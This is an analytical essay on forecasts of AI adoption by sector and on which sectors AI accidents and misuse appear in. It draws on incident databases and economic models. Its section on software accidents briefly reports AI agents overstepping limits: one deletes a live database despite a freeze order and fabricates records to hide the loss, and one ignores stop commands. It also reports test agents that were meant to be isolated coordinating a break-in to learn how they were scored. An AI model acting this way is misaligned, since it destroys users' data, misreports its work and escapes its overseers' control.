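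The economists focus on the medium case. AI is cheap and takes instructions in ordinary language, which favours fast adoption, but they expect firms to need large investments in data, skills and reorganisation to use it deeply. They therefore count only firms that use AI intensively in their core work, about 4% on average across OECD countries at the start of the forecast. In the forecasts, every country follows a curve of the same shape, starting at the point that matches its current share. In leading countries such as the United States, South Korea, Israel and Ireland, adoption reaches about 30% by 2034 in the slow case and 60% in the fast case. In Mexico and Colombia it reaches between 2% and 10%.

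Even the OECD's fast case is slower than a simple extrapolation. If the log-odds of an American firm using AI to produce goods and services kept rising by 0.55 a year from August 2025, with no ceiling, the share of firms using it would pass 60% in 2030. The OECD therefore assumes that growth will slow well before every firm has adopted AI.

To get from adoption to productivity in sector $i$ of country $c$, the study multiplies three numbers:

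$$\text{gain}_{ic} = \text{gain per task} \times \text{exposure}_{ic} \times \text{rise in adoption}_{c}$$

The gain per task is 30%, the average from the three most precise experiments on workers using AI. Results from individual experiments range from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. Exposure comes from the 2023 task ratings. In the baseline, 52% of tasks are exposed in IT services, 48% in finance, 45% in professional services, and between 10% and 20% in construction. If adoption rises by 40 percentage points, the formula gives $0.30 \times 0.48 \times 0.40$, or 5.8%, for finance, and about 1.8% for a construction sector with 15% exposure. Across all scenarios, ten-year gains range from about 1% in farming, fishing and wood products to over 10% in IT services, finance, telecommunications and professional services.

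The formula applies the same rise in adoption to every sector in a country. Filippucci and colleagues note that firms in knowledge-intensive services report adoption rates of up to 25%, compared with below 5% in manufacturing, but for simplicity they assume this gap stays constant in percentage points. The sectors' gains therefore differ only because their exposure differs, and the study does not forecast which sector will adopt AI sooner.

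This simplification raises the forecasts for lagging sectors. Suppose adoption in a leading sector goes from 25% to 65%, while a lagging sector starts at 4%. If the gap between them stays constant, the lagging sector reaches 44%. If both sectors' log-odds rise at the same speed, it reaches only 19%. Its adoption then rises by 15 percentage points instead of 40, and its productivity gain is well under half as large.

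The medium case adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points to annual growth in income per person in OECD members. The fast case adds 0.2 to 1.2 points, and the slow case, which also assumes less capable AI, adds 0.03 to 0.4. Trade spreads some of the gains, since a country with few AI users can import cheaper services from one with many. But when Filippucci and colleagues modeled AI adoption in every country except one, the excluded country gained little because its exports had to compete with cheaper ones.

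They also model learning from suppliers. A retailer that buys from a logistics company using AI might adopt similar systems to manage its stock. When this learning is strong, productivity gains in the model triple for some Latin American countries. Sectors could learn from each other in the same way, in which case a sector that buys most of its services from early adopters would start using AI sooner than its own staff and equipment suggest.

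### Forecasts by experts and by firms

Expert panels and economic models mostly forecast totals for the whole economy. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025) forecasts that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth in the United States will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade as adoption saturates, but it doesn't give a peak year for each sector.

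*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected monthly forecasts from 339 specialists in industry, universities and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. In log-odds, that is a rise of a little under 0.3 a year, about half the rate at which firms have been starting to use AI, so the panel expects the share of hours assisted by AI to grow more slowly than the share of firms using it has. The panel's closest question to a forecast by sector, asked in August and September 2025 and described in LEAP (2025), was how far AI would spread through publications in physics, materials science and medicine by 2030. AI's spread through medical research papers is a poor guide to its use in treating hospital patients.

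*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also gives forecasts for the whole economy. Economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61.4% on average, but their median growth forecast was close to the historical trend. Their reasons included slow adoption and the effects of earlier general-purpose technologies on growth.

The only regular forecasts by sector come from firms themselves. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, and *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compared their answers with what firms reported half a year later. Adoption at first grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. According to the trade publication TechInformed, firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using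 AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Firms in finance and professional services still underestimated how much their AI use would grow.

Later figures suggest that firms are again slightly underestimating how much they will use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that about 18% of firms used AI in April 2026, and their answers implied about 22% by the autumn. The October surveys showed between 24% and 25%. Six months is too short for most planning, but these answers are useful for correcting longer forecasts. If finance firms keep adopting AI faster than they expected while restaurants adopt it more slowly than they expected, the assumption that sectors adopt at equal speeds is wrong.

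### Why adoption might take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: inventing a method, building a product from it, deciding to use the product, and spreading that use through society. A company can release a better model quickly, but the other stages depend on people. Developers have to learn what a particular trade needs, and much of that knowledge is unwritten. Users then have to change their habits, and firms have to change their procedures. Each sector, and sometimes each organisation, has to go through this trial and correction, so progress in one sector helps the next less than one might hope.

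They argue that the loop is slowest where errors are dangerous. In earlier work, they compiled about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old, and none used a modern design such as the transformer. Complex models are hard to test for every situation in which they will be used. The hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. That input could not help the tool give early warning, because it depended on a doctor having already started treatment.

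Regulators respond to such worries with rules that delay adoption. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. After the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because engineers could not let them learn from unlimited mistakes on public roads.

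Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI is spreading unusually fast in ordinary work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That adoption looks fast next to personal computers, which had reached 20% of adults after three years. However, computers were expensive, and the comparison ignores hours of use.

### Why it might be much faster

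The case for faster adoption is that a firm can start using AI without rebuilding its equipment. AI also gets better and cheaper as it spreads, and an improved model reaches every customer at once. Filippucci and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of AI models of a given quality fell by about 80% in two years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the third argument, that AI can help install itself. Better models would then shorten the later stages as well, so adoption would accelerate, and the sectors with the fewest programmers would benefit most.

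Forecasters disagree mainly about how long it will take for AI to be used once it is capable. In a large survey described in the same report, AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires deployment, was 2116. Part of this 69-year gap comes from how the questions were worded, since wording changes alone can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years. Both dates were also much earlier than in the previous survey, the second by 48 years. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mostly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how soon it would arrive.

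### The forecasters' record

Recent forecasts of what AI can do have been poor, usually because they were too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) made the largest errors. AI researchers did better but also underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

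Most of Todd's scoring concerns test results, the length of tasks AI can complete, and revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. On the one item that measures adoption, most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. No item covers adoption by sector, and revenue totals do not show which industries paid.

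Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so a forecaster could badly underestimate AI's abilities and still be accurate about the economy. Some forecasts of ability were accurate too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The forecasts were almost exact on FrontierMath (40% against 40.7%) and 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills.

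Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that well-known AI forecasters succeeded by extending steady technical trends but did much worse on politics and culture. For instance, the scenario *AI 2027* was roughly on track technically but wrongly expected China to centralise its AI companies by mid-2026. The evidence is limited to a couple of scenarios by overlapping groups of writers. Still, the same weakness may affect forecasts of adoption by sector, because adoption depends on licensing, liability and competition between firms, which are closer to politics than to a benchmark trend.

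### What the adoption record shows so far

Judged by the OECD's historical comparisons, first use of AI is spreading quickly. Four years after ChatGPT's release, about a quarter of American firms use AI in some business function, slightly more than the share that had electricity after ten years. The comparison overstates AI's progress, because a firm where one employee uses a chatbot counts the same as a factory that installed wiring. Only about 10% of American firms reported using AI to produce goods and services in September 2025.

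The data don't yet show the acceleration that self-installing AI should produce. The speed of first use was about 0.55 a year under the old Census question and 0.47 under the new one, though the change in wording makes these rates only loosely comparable. Starting to use a chatbot takes little installation anyway, so any acceleration should appear first in depth of use. Pauses in the data are also easy to misread. Willison recalls a chart from September 2025 that seemed to show large companies' use declining. A year later, under the new, broader question, the share of large companies using AI had been rising steadily for months.

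Extrapolating AI's share of working time gives a forecast between the two positions. If the log-odds of that share keep rising by about 0.3 a year, as they did between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and the share has no ceiling, AI will assist with half of all working hours around 2035. That is much faster than electricity, which took forty years, although an hour can count as assisted even if the worker only used AI to check one fact.

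*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds small effects on productivity so far and small, mixed effects on jobs. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on productivity or jobs at their own firms over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. These findings are consistent with either slow adoption or the early stage of fast adoption, because forecasters on both sides expect firms to reorganise before they see gains.

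The evidence supports the claim about safety better for deep use than for first use. Finance and health care both face strict rules, yet finance is among the leading sectors in the share of firms using AI, and health care is average. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns dangerous tasks, and a clinic can use AI for letters and appointments without using it for diagnosis. Large financial companies, two-thirds of which are still running pilots, fit their argument better. Old computer systems could cause the same delay, and the data on S&P 500 firms can't separate the two causes.

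Two well-known predictions about particular occupations also fit the safety argument. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website that grades prominent claims, marks both as missed. The first was that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and the second was that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. The coding prediction came true within about a year of its date at one unusually keen company, Anthropic, where AI's share of the company's own code had passed 90% by September 2026. Programmers can test code before anyone relies on it and can usually undo a mistake. Radiologists are still at work five years after they were predicted to be obsolete. A single adoption date for health care would average the appointments desk, which may already use AI every day, with diagnosis, which could take many years longer.

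## Which sectors early AI accidents appear in

The order in which sectors adopt AI is a poor guide to where accidents (harm that nobody intended) appear, except in the information sector, which leads in both AI use and recorded incidents. Sectors that use AI more have more occasions for something to go wrong, but the share of firms using AI varies less than fivefold between American sectors, from 8% to 37%, while the harm from a single mistake can range from a false footnote to a death.

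### The accident formula

The expected number of accidents in a sector, $A$, depends on how many firms use AI, how often they use it, and how often a use ends in harm:

$$A = N \times a \times u \times h \qquad\qquad R = A \times r$$

Here $N$ is the number of firms in the sector, $a$ is the share that use AI, $u$ is the number of uses per adopting firm in a year, and $h$ is the harm per use. $R$ is the number of accidents in public records, and $r$ is the chance that an accident is publicly recorded. Adoption surveys measure only $a$, and incident databases measure only $R$.

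Suppose two sectors have the same number of firms, and the firms that adopt AI use it equally often in both. The figures below are invented, and harm per use is relative to the first sector.

| | Early adopter | Late adopter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | 40% | 10% |
| Harm per use | 1 | 6 |
| Accidents | 40 | 60 |
| Chance that an accident is recorded | 30% | 10% |
| Recorded accidents | 12 | 6 |

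The late-adopting sector has 50% more accidents than the early-adopting sector but half as many recorded accidents. The early adopter uses AI four times as much, so a late adopter will have more accidents if it has more than four times as many accidents per use.

The sector with more accidents can also change as adoption grows. If the late adopter's harm per use were 3 instead of 6, the early adopter would have more accidents today, 40 against 30. But if adoption in both sectors followed a logistic curve at a speed of 0.5, close to the recent American rate, it would reach 64% in the early adopter and 23% in the late adopter after two years. The late adopter would then have more accidents, 70 against 64, because adoption grows proportionally faster when it is low.

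A count of accidents also gives a false footnote the same weight as a death, so insurers multiply by severity. The pricing formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* starts with severity, probability and exposure, then adjusts for the AI system's design, the sector, and the risk that many customers suffer the same failure at once. The paper recommends measuring exposure by how much AI a company uses, because a firm with one tool for summarising documents may have the same revenue as a firm with fleets of customer-service agents.

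### Why some sectors catch errors in time

Harm per use depends partly on whether anyone can catch a mistake before it does damage. The best-known account of when people fail to do so is *Normal Accidents* (1984), which the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, an indicator light led the operators to believe it was closed, and they cut back the cooling water that the reactor needed. Each failure was minor, but nobody understood the combination in time to prevent the meltdown.

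Perrow sorted organisations by two properties, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that nobody planned, so small failures can combine into something that operators don't recognise. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with no slack to correct a mistake. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, a university is complex but loosely coupled, and a post office is neither complex nor tightly coupled. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both properties, and that extra safety devices may not prevent them, because each device is another part that can fail.

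Other researchers replied that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents, which they credited to training, backup systems and a habit of reporting mistakes. A sector's complexity and coupling are also hard to score before an accident has happened. Still, Perrow's argument is a reason to expect harm per use to differ widely between sectors. Weeks can pass between a lawyer's filing and a judge's ruling, and the opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to check the filing, while a faulty trading program can lose large sums in seconds.

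AI can make a sector more complex, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a language model might fail. It can also make the sector more tightly coupled, because an agent that acts without waiting for a person leaves less time to catch mistakes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a study in which two AI agents received the same scam and each correctly judged it to be fake. They then agreed with each other instead of verifying it independently, which left them overconfident about the security of the system they were overseeing.

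Sectors also share suppliers. According to the same report, three companies provide the models used in over 80% of deployments, so a single defect could cause accidents in banks, shops and clinics on the same day. Ranking the sectors would not help predict such an accident.

### When firms adopt too fast

Firms decide when to adopt AI, and they have more reason to consider harm to themselves than harm to others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how this affects the speed and order of adoption. In the model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but if one is, it has a constant chance of arriving each year, so every year without one makes people more confident that there won't be one. If a disaster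 does strike, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

Acemoglu and Lensman compare firms' choices with those of an imaginary planner who counts everybody's costs. In the simple case where the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the planner switches sector $i$ when:

$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(\delta_i - 1)\,Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

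The left side is the immediate gain in output, where $Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are output with the new and the old technology. On the right, $\mu$ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it would arrive, and $\eta$ is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds up, over all later years, the old output that a stuck sector can no longer produce and the damage beyond what the new technology is worth. The sector's damage is $\delta_i$ times its new output. The discount rate is $\rho$, and the old and new technologies grow at rates $g_O$ and $g_N$.

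Gradual adoption is best in this model because it limits how many sectors are stuck if the disaster happens, and while $\mu$ is still high, waiting does less harm than being stuck. The planner switches the least dangerous sectors first and the most dangerous last.

To illustrate their model, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, an average wait of 20 years if it is, a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back, and damage of one to five times a sector's output. After 30 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 5%. The optimal level of adoption at that point is 29% of sectors if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, but 14% if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth makes slower adoption optimal because a more capable technology would do more damage in a disaster, and because delay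 matters little when most of the benefit lies far in the future.

Firms switch faster than the planner would because they count only part of the damage. In the illustration, a firm counts the square root of the damage, measured as a multiple of output, so damage of four times output counts as two times output. In the slower-growth case, about 92% of sectors would have switched after 30 years, compared with 29% under the planner.

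Sectors may also adopt AI in the wrong order. If the sectors that could do the most damage to others bear little of that damage themselves, they will adopt first when they should adopt last. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A uniform tax on AI would delay adoption in every sector without changing the order, which could be changed by keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

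The model's parameters are only illustrative, and its disaster includes misuse as well as accidents. People in the model learn only from the passing of time, and the economists leave learning from early adopters' mistakes for later research. A year without news of a disaster is reassuring only if people would have heard about one.

### What the incident databases collect

Most of what researchers know about AI accidents comes from news reports. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Volunteers submit articles, and editors sort them into incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026 and that 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of the submissions.

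The OECD's monitor is much larger and mostly automatic. Language models read clusters of news articles and classify each cluster as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly have led to an incident) or neither. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at about the same time. The software processes news in four-day windows, so it can count one event as several incidents when articles about it appear further apart.

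*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, combined these two sources with the AIAAIC Repository. The OECD monitor supplied 72% of the 9,705 entries in the combined data, so its trends largely reflect what automated news analysis picks up.

Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions for an accident to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If each step had a 50% chance of happening, one accident in 64 would enter the database.

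AI harms are more likely to be covered in some sectors than in others. Mengesha and colleagues expect good coverage of sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers in regulated sectors, such as a fatal crash that a regulator investigates. They expect almost no coverage of a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few journalists write in English.

The contents of an incident database also depend on what its editors search for. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, and about 15 of them concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The editor, Atherton, explains in *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) that reports of fake election videos prompted him to search the Kosovar press and work backwards. He warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Incidents can also enter the database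 years late. One addition is a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, made after police allegedly relied on a facial recognition match.

Media attention also shifts over time. The abstract of the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) describes 14 themes, some with a growing share of coverage, some with a shrinking share, and some that come and go. A theme's share of coverage may shrink even if the related harm does not.

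Sector labels can also mislead. The OECD monitor lists one attempted fraud, in which a scammer used an AI-made picture to persuade an elderly man to send money, under financial and insurance services, although no bank's AI went wrong. The label is based on where the money would have been lost, while adoption surveys measure who uses AI.

Companies' own reports do little to fill the gaps. *The AI Risk Observatory* found almost no accounts of actual harm in British annual reports. American companies also disclose little. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the three databases and removed duplicates and reports without actual harm, leaving 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. It compared 1,901 of these with the risk warnings that the companies involved had given investors before and after each incident. The companies had reported fewer than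 2% of the incidents.

Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. This fits Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that firms mainly consider damage that affects them, although the study measured what companies disclosed, not what they paid.

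Accidents are also a minority in the databases, where misuse makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents and failures of AI systems only 13%. Allmendinger and colleagues sort incidents by type of risk, not by sector, but the company names give a rough idea of the sectors involved. Five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the 1,901 incidents in the company sample. In 2016–19, all 36 system failures of a disclosed type involved Tesla. In 2024–26, 165 of 307 involved Alphabet, which owns Google, and 56 involved Tesla. Recorded failures have therefore spread from driver assistance to search engines and chatbots, roughly as one would expect from the growth in AI use. But the sample includes only companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, so it leaves out OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

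### Separating harm from exposure

A rising number of incidents could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that people use it more, or that journalists write about it more. In a 2026 framework, Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these explanations by estimating harm and exposure in two periods and comparing their growth. Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened. If harm grows more slowly than exposure, harm per exposure is falling, even though total harm is rising.

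As a worked example, Mengesha and colleagues estimate how many conversations there are in which Americans raise suicide or self-harm with a chatbot and it encourages them or fails to discourage them. Nobody publishes this number, so they derived it from other figures. They estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of chatbot traffic and the American share of its users. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and they applied that rate to all chatbots. They put the share of undesired replies at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI improved its default model.

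| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |
| Harmful replies per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.55-fold |

Raw counts from the databases show a much larger increase than the filtered ones. In the AI Incident Database, estimated harmful conversations rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two articles, one about an OpenAI statement and one about harmful chatbot characters, neither of which was about a single event. The OECD monitor had eight matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

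The estimate is rough because it assumes that people behave the same way on every chatbot, though teenagers often use character apps that tend to agree with them. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for plausible errors, they gave a 59% chance that exposure was rising while harm per exposure fell, a 10% chance that both were rising, and a 32% chance that the data were inconclusive.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* reaches a similar result for AI in general. From 2023 to 2025, its index of incidents grew by roughly 100% a year and its index of usage by roughly 350% a year. Incidents almost quadrupled, while the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of the 45 versions of the analysis that left out one or two data sources. The remaining version kept only companies' own figures, which are incomplete for 2023.

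The size of the decline depends heavily on the figures compared. Publicly reported incidents roughly doubled while business spending on access to AI models grew 25-fold, so reported incidents per dollar spent fell by 91%. In the only comparison that uses a single company's data, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. The true decline may be larger, because companies that invest more in detection find more violations. An AI insurance company led the study and has an interest in showing that the risks are insurable.

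Neither study estimates harm per exposure by sector. If harm per exposure falls with experience, late adopters might inherit safer tools and have fewer accidents per use than early adopters did at the same stage. The opposite could happen if sectors adopt late because mistakes in them are more dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their safety explanation for slow adoption. The worst cases also seem to be growing more severe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts a chatbot that invented a refund policy for Air Canada in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits that families have filed since 2025.

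### Accidents in software and law

The software sector has adopted AI agents the most, and its accidents often begin with an agent that has permission to make changes. A user of the coding platform Replit told its agent to freeze all changes, but the agent deleted a live database and then made up about 4,000 records to cover the loss. Atherton's list includes an incident in which an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of a director of AI alignment at Meta in February 2026, despite her commands to stop. The following month, an internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who should not have seen it.

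These accidents fit Perrow's idea of tight coupling, because the agent acted before anyone could intervene. They were also easy to attribute, since software keeps logs and the people affected knew what an AI agent was. By contrast, a small clinic might never learn that AI caused its booking system to lose appointments.

The most striking accident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents being tested for their ability to hack broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that many had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. The break-in counts as an accident because nobody at OpenAI intended it.

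Adoption figures don't cover this kind of exposure, because the agents were not doing a customer's work. AI companies run the most capable systems internally before anyone else can adopt them, so some of the earliest accidents with each generation of AI should happen inside those companies, regardless of which other sectors adopt it first.

In law, the typical accident is a false citation. A lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, the chatbot invents some, and the lawyer files them without checking. Atherton groups 19 of the 148 new incidents as failures in legal and other formal records, and at least nine of those involve courts. In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI errors. Specialised software doesn't remove the problem, since an AI research assistant from the legal publisher Westlaw reportedly produced false quotations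 in another case.

A false citation in a court filing usually does limited harm because there is time to catch it before the court rules. The opposing lawyers or the judge look up the case and fail to find it, and the court punishes the lawyer who cited it. This check can fail, and in August 2024 an Indian company tribunal reportedly issued a decision that relied on precedents invented by AI.

Courts also publish their rulings, so a lawyer's mistake is much more likely to enter a database than a consultant's. The same group of incidents includes a KPMG report with allegedly invented citations, which came to light because the report was public. The firm's private advice to clients would not face the same scrutiny. Published rulings may therefore explain law's prominence in the records as much as lawyers' heavy use of AI does.

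### Accidents that business surveys miss

Transport has many accidents for a sector where few firms use AI. Of the 148 new incidents, 18 involve physical machines, mostly robotaxis. One Waymo car reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway, and another reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, so these accidents came from a technology company entering transport rather than from existing taxi firms adopting AI. A survey showing that few haulage and taxi firms use AI would therefore not help predict such accidents.

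Transport is also one of the few sectors with a good measure of exposure, because companies count the miles their cars drive. Mengesha and colleagues cite Waymo's figure of over 200 million fully autonomous miles by February 2026. They treat official crash filings as the strongest kind of evidence, a kind few other sectors have.

A hospital that refuses to use AI has fewer AI accidents of its own, but AI products from other sectors may still harm its patients. Mengesha and colleagues note that medical organisations have been relatively slow to adopt AI, and that patients have turned to general chatbots instead. In a December 2025 survey, 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share a year earlier. About 72% of them had used ChatGPT, and 15% had used a product from a health-care provider. If a general chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the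 accident will probably be counted in the information sector.

The Census survey doesn't cover police forces, armies or most public schools. Atherton lists incidents in Maryland and Florida in which police use of facial recognition allegedly led to wrongful arrests. In June 2025 a US Navy unmanned vessel reportedly capsized a support boat after receiving a command sent by mistake.

The most serious case is the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. It killed about 120 children, according to *Newsweek*. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the company Palantir, but AI's role in the strike is disputed. *Newsweek* reported in November that press accounts citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence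 that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

The Minab strike was an AI accident as well as a human failure if officers relied too heavily on the system, but it could have happened without AI if the intelligence was out of date. Ranking sectors by deaths could therefore put the military first or leave it out, depending on the outcome of one investigation. The strike also led to a lesser accident in the information sector in March, when the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified a genuine photograph of the graveyard as a picture of an unrelated disaster.

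### Incidents divided by adoption

Researchers have labelled some of the AI Incident Database's entries by the sector where the AI was used. Information and communication has the most entries, at 82, followed by arts and entertainment (35), transport and storage (28), and wholesale and retail (20). Law enforcement has 16, education and health care have 15 each, and public administration has 13. Finance and professional services have at most 11 each.

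For sectors with comparable figures, the table divides these counts by the share of American firms using AI at the end of 2025 (May 2026 for retail).

| Sector | Incidents | Firms using AI | Incidents per percentage point of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 82 | 37% | 2.2 |
| Wholesale and retail | 20 | 13–14% | 1.5 |
| Health care | 15 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Finance | 11 or fewer | 30% | 0.4 or less |
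| Professional services | 11 or fewer | 33% | 0.3 or less |

The number of incidents per percentage point of AI adoption, shown in the last column, varies at least sixfold across sectors, so adoption alone does not explain where incidents occur. Finance and professional services rank just behind information in AI use but have fewer incidents than shops and hospitals. Transport has no exact adoption figure here, but if its share were about 10%, which is plausible for a lagging sector, it would have 2.8 incidents per point, more than information.

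Dividing incidents by adoption share gives a crude comparison. The sector labels cover only a few hundred of more than 1,600 incidents, and the labeled incidents include misuse, so a fake video on a social network can count as an information-sector incident. The incidents built up over years, while each adoption share is a snapshot from late 2025 or, for retail, May 2026. Dividing by the number of adopting firms would be better, and it would widen the information sector's lead over retail and health care, which have far more firms. Dividing by the number of uses would probably narrow that lead, because information firms use AI more heavily.

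Some of the ranking may also be out of date. Professional services would probably rank higher in a new count, because the database has since added many false court citations. Finance could rank low because banks check their models carefully, or because they can settle with customers privately without journalists hearing of it. In the formula, careful checking lowers $h$ and secrecy lowers $r$, but either would produce the same count.

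On this evidence, the information sector leads in both AI adoption and accidents, but among the other sectors the order of accidents hardly matches the order of adoption. The information sector's lead in accidents is probably real, because it appears in the labelled incidents, the companies involved, and the cases of agents that acted on their own. Transport and the armed forces have had serious accidents, although few transport firms report using AI and the adoption surveys don't reach the armed forces.

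Finance may be the best test of whether Perrow's two properties matter more than adoption. Parts of the industry, such as trading and payments, are tightly coupled, and two-thirds of large American financial companies were still running AI pilots in 2025. If accidents depend mainly on use, they should rise in proportion to it as those pilots go into production. A much faster rise would mean that harm per use in finance was higher than the early records suggested.

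## Where AI misuse appears

Most AI accidents start when someone in a sector uses AI, but misuse, meaning intentional harm done with AI, starts with an offender who may have no connection to the victim's sector. A pensioner who has never used a chatbot can lose her savings to a faked video of a politician, and pupils at a school that bans AI can use it at home to make sexual images of classmates. Adoption surveys miss both cases because they ask organisations about their own use. Forecasting misuse therefore requires knowing how fast offenders adopt AI and whom they target.

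### What makes a target worth attacking

An offender who wants money weighs what an attempt will probably bring in against what it costs. In simplified form, an attempt pays if:

$$s \times V > c + F$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the attempt succeeds, $V$ is the money it brings in if it does, and $c$ is the cost of trying, including the value of the offender's time. $F$ is the expected penalty, which is the chance that the police catch the offender multiplied by the punishment. The formula does not include the share of firms in the victim's sector that use AI.

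Offenders are drawn to savings accounts and rich countries because there is more money to take, $V$. Daily Baltic's *AI helps cybercriminals target victims more precisely* (2026) describes a survey of 22,200 people in 15 European countries, from which researchers estimated that fraud cost Europeans about €50 billion in a year. Average losses were highest in Switzerland, Denmark and Belgium.

The chance of success, $s$, depends partly on how people and institutions check identity. A familiar face or voice used to be fairly good proof, but AI can now fake both. Atherton records a case from Ahmedabad in April 2026 in which fraudsters reportedly used deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) to change the mobile number linked to a businessman's national identity record.

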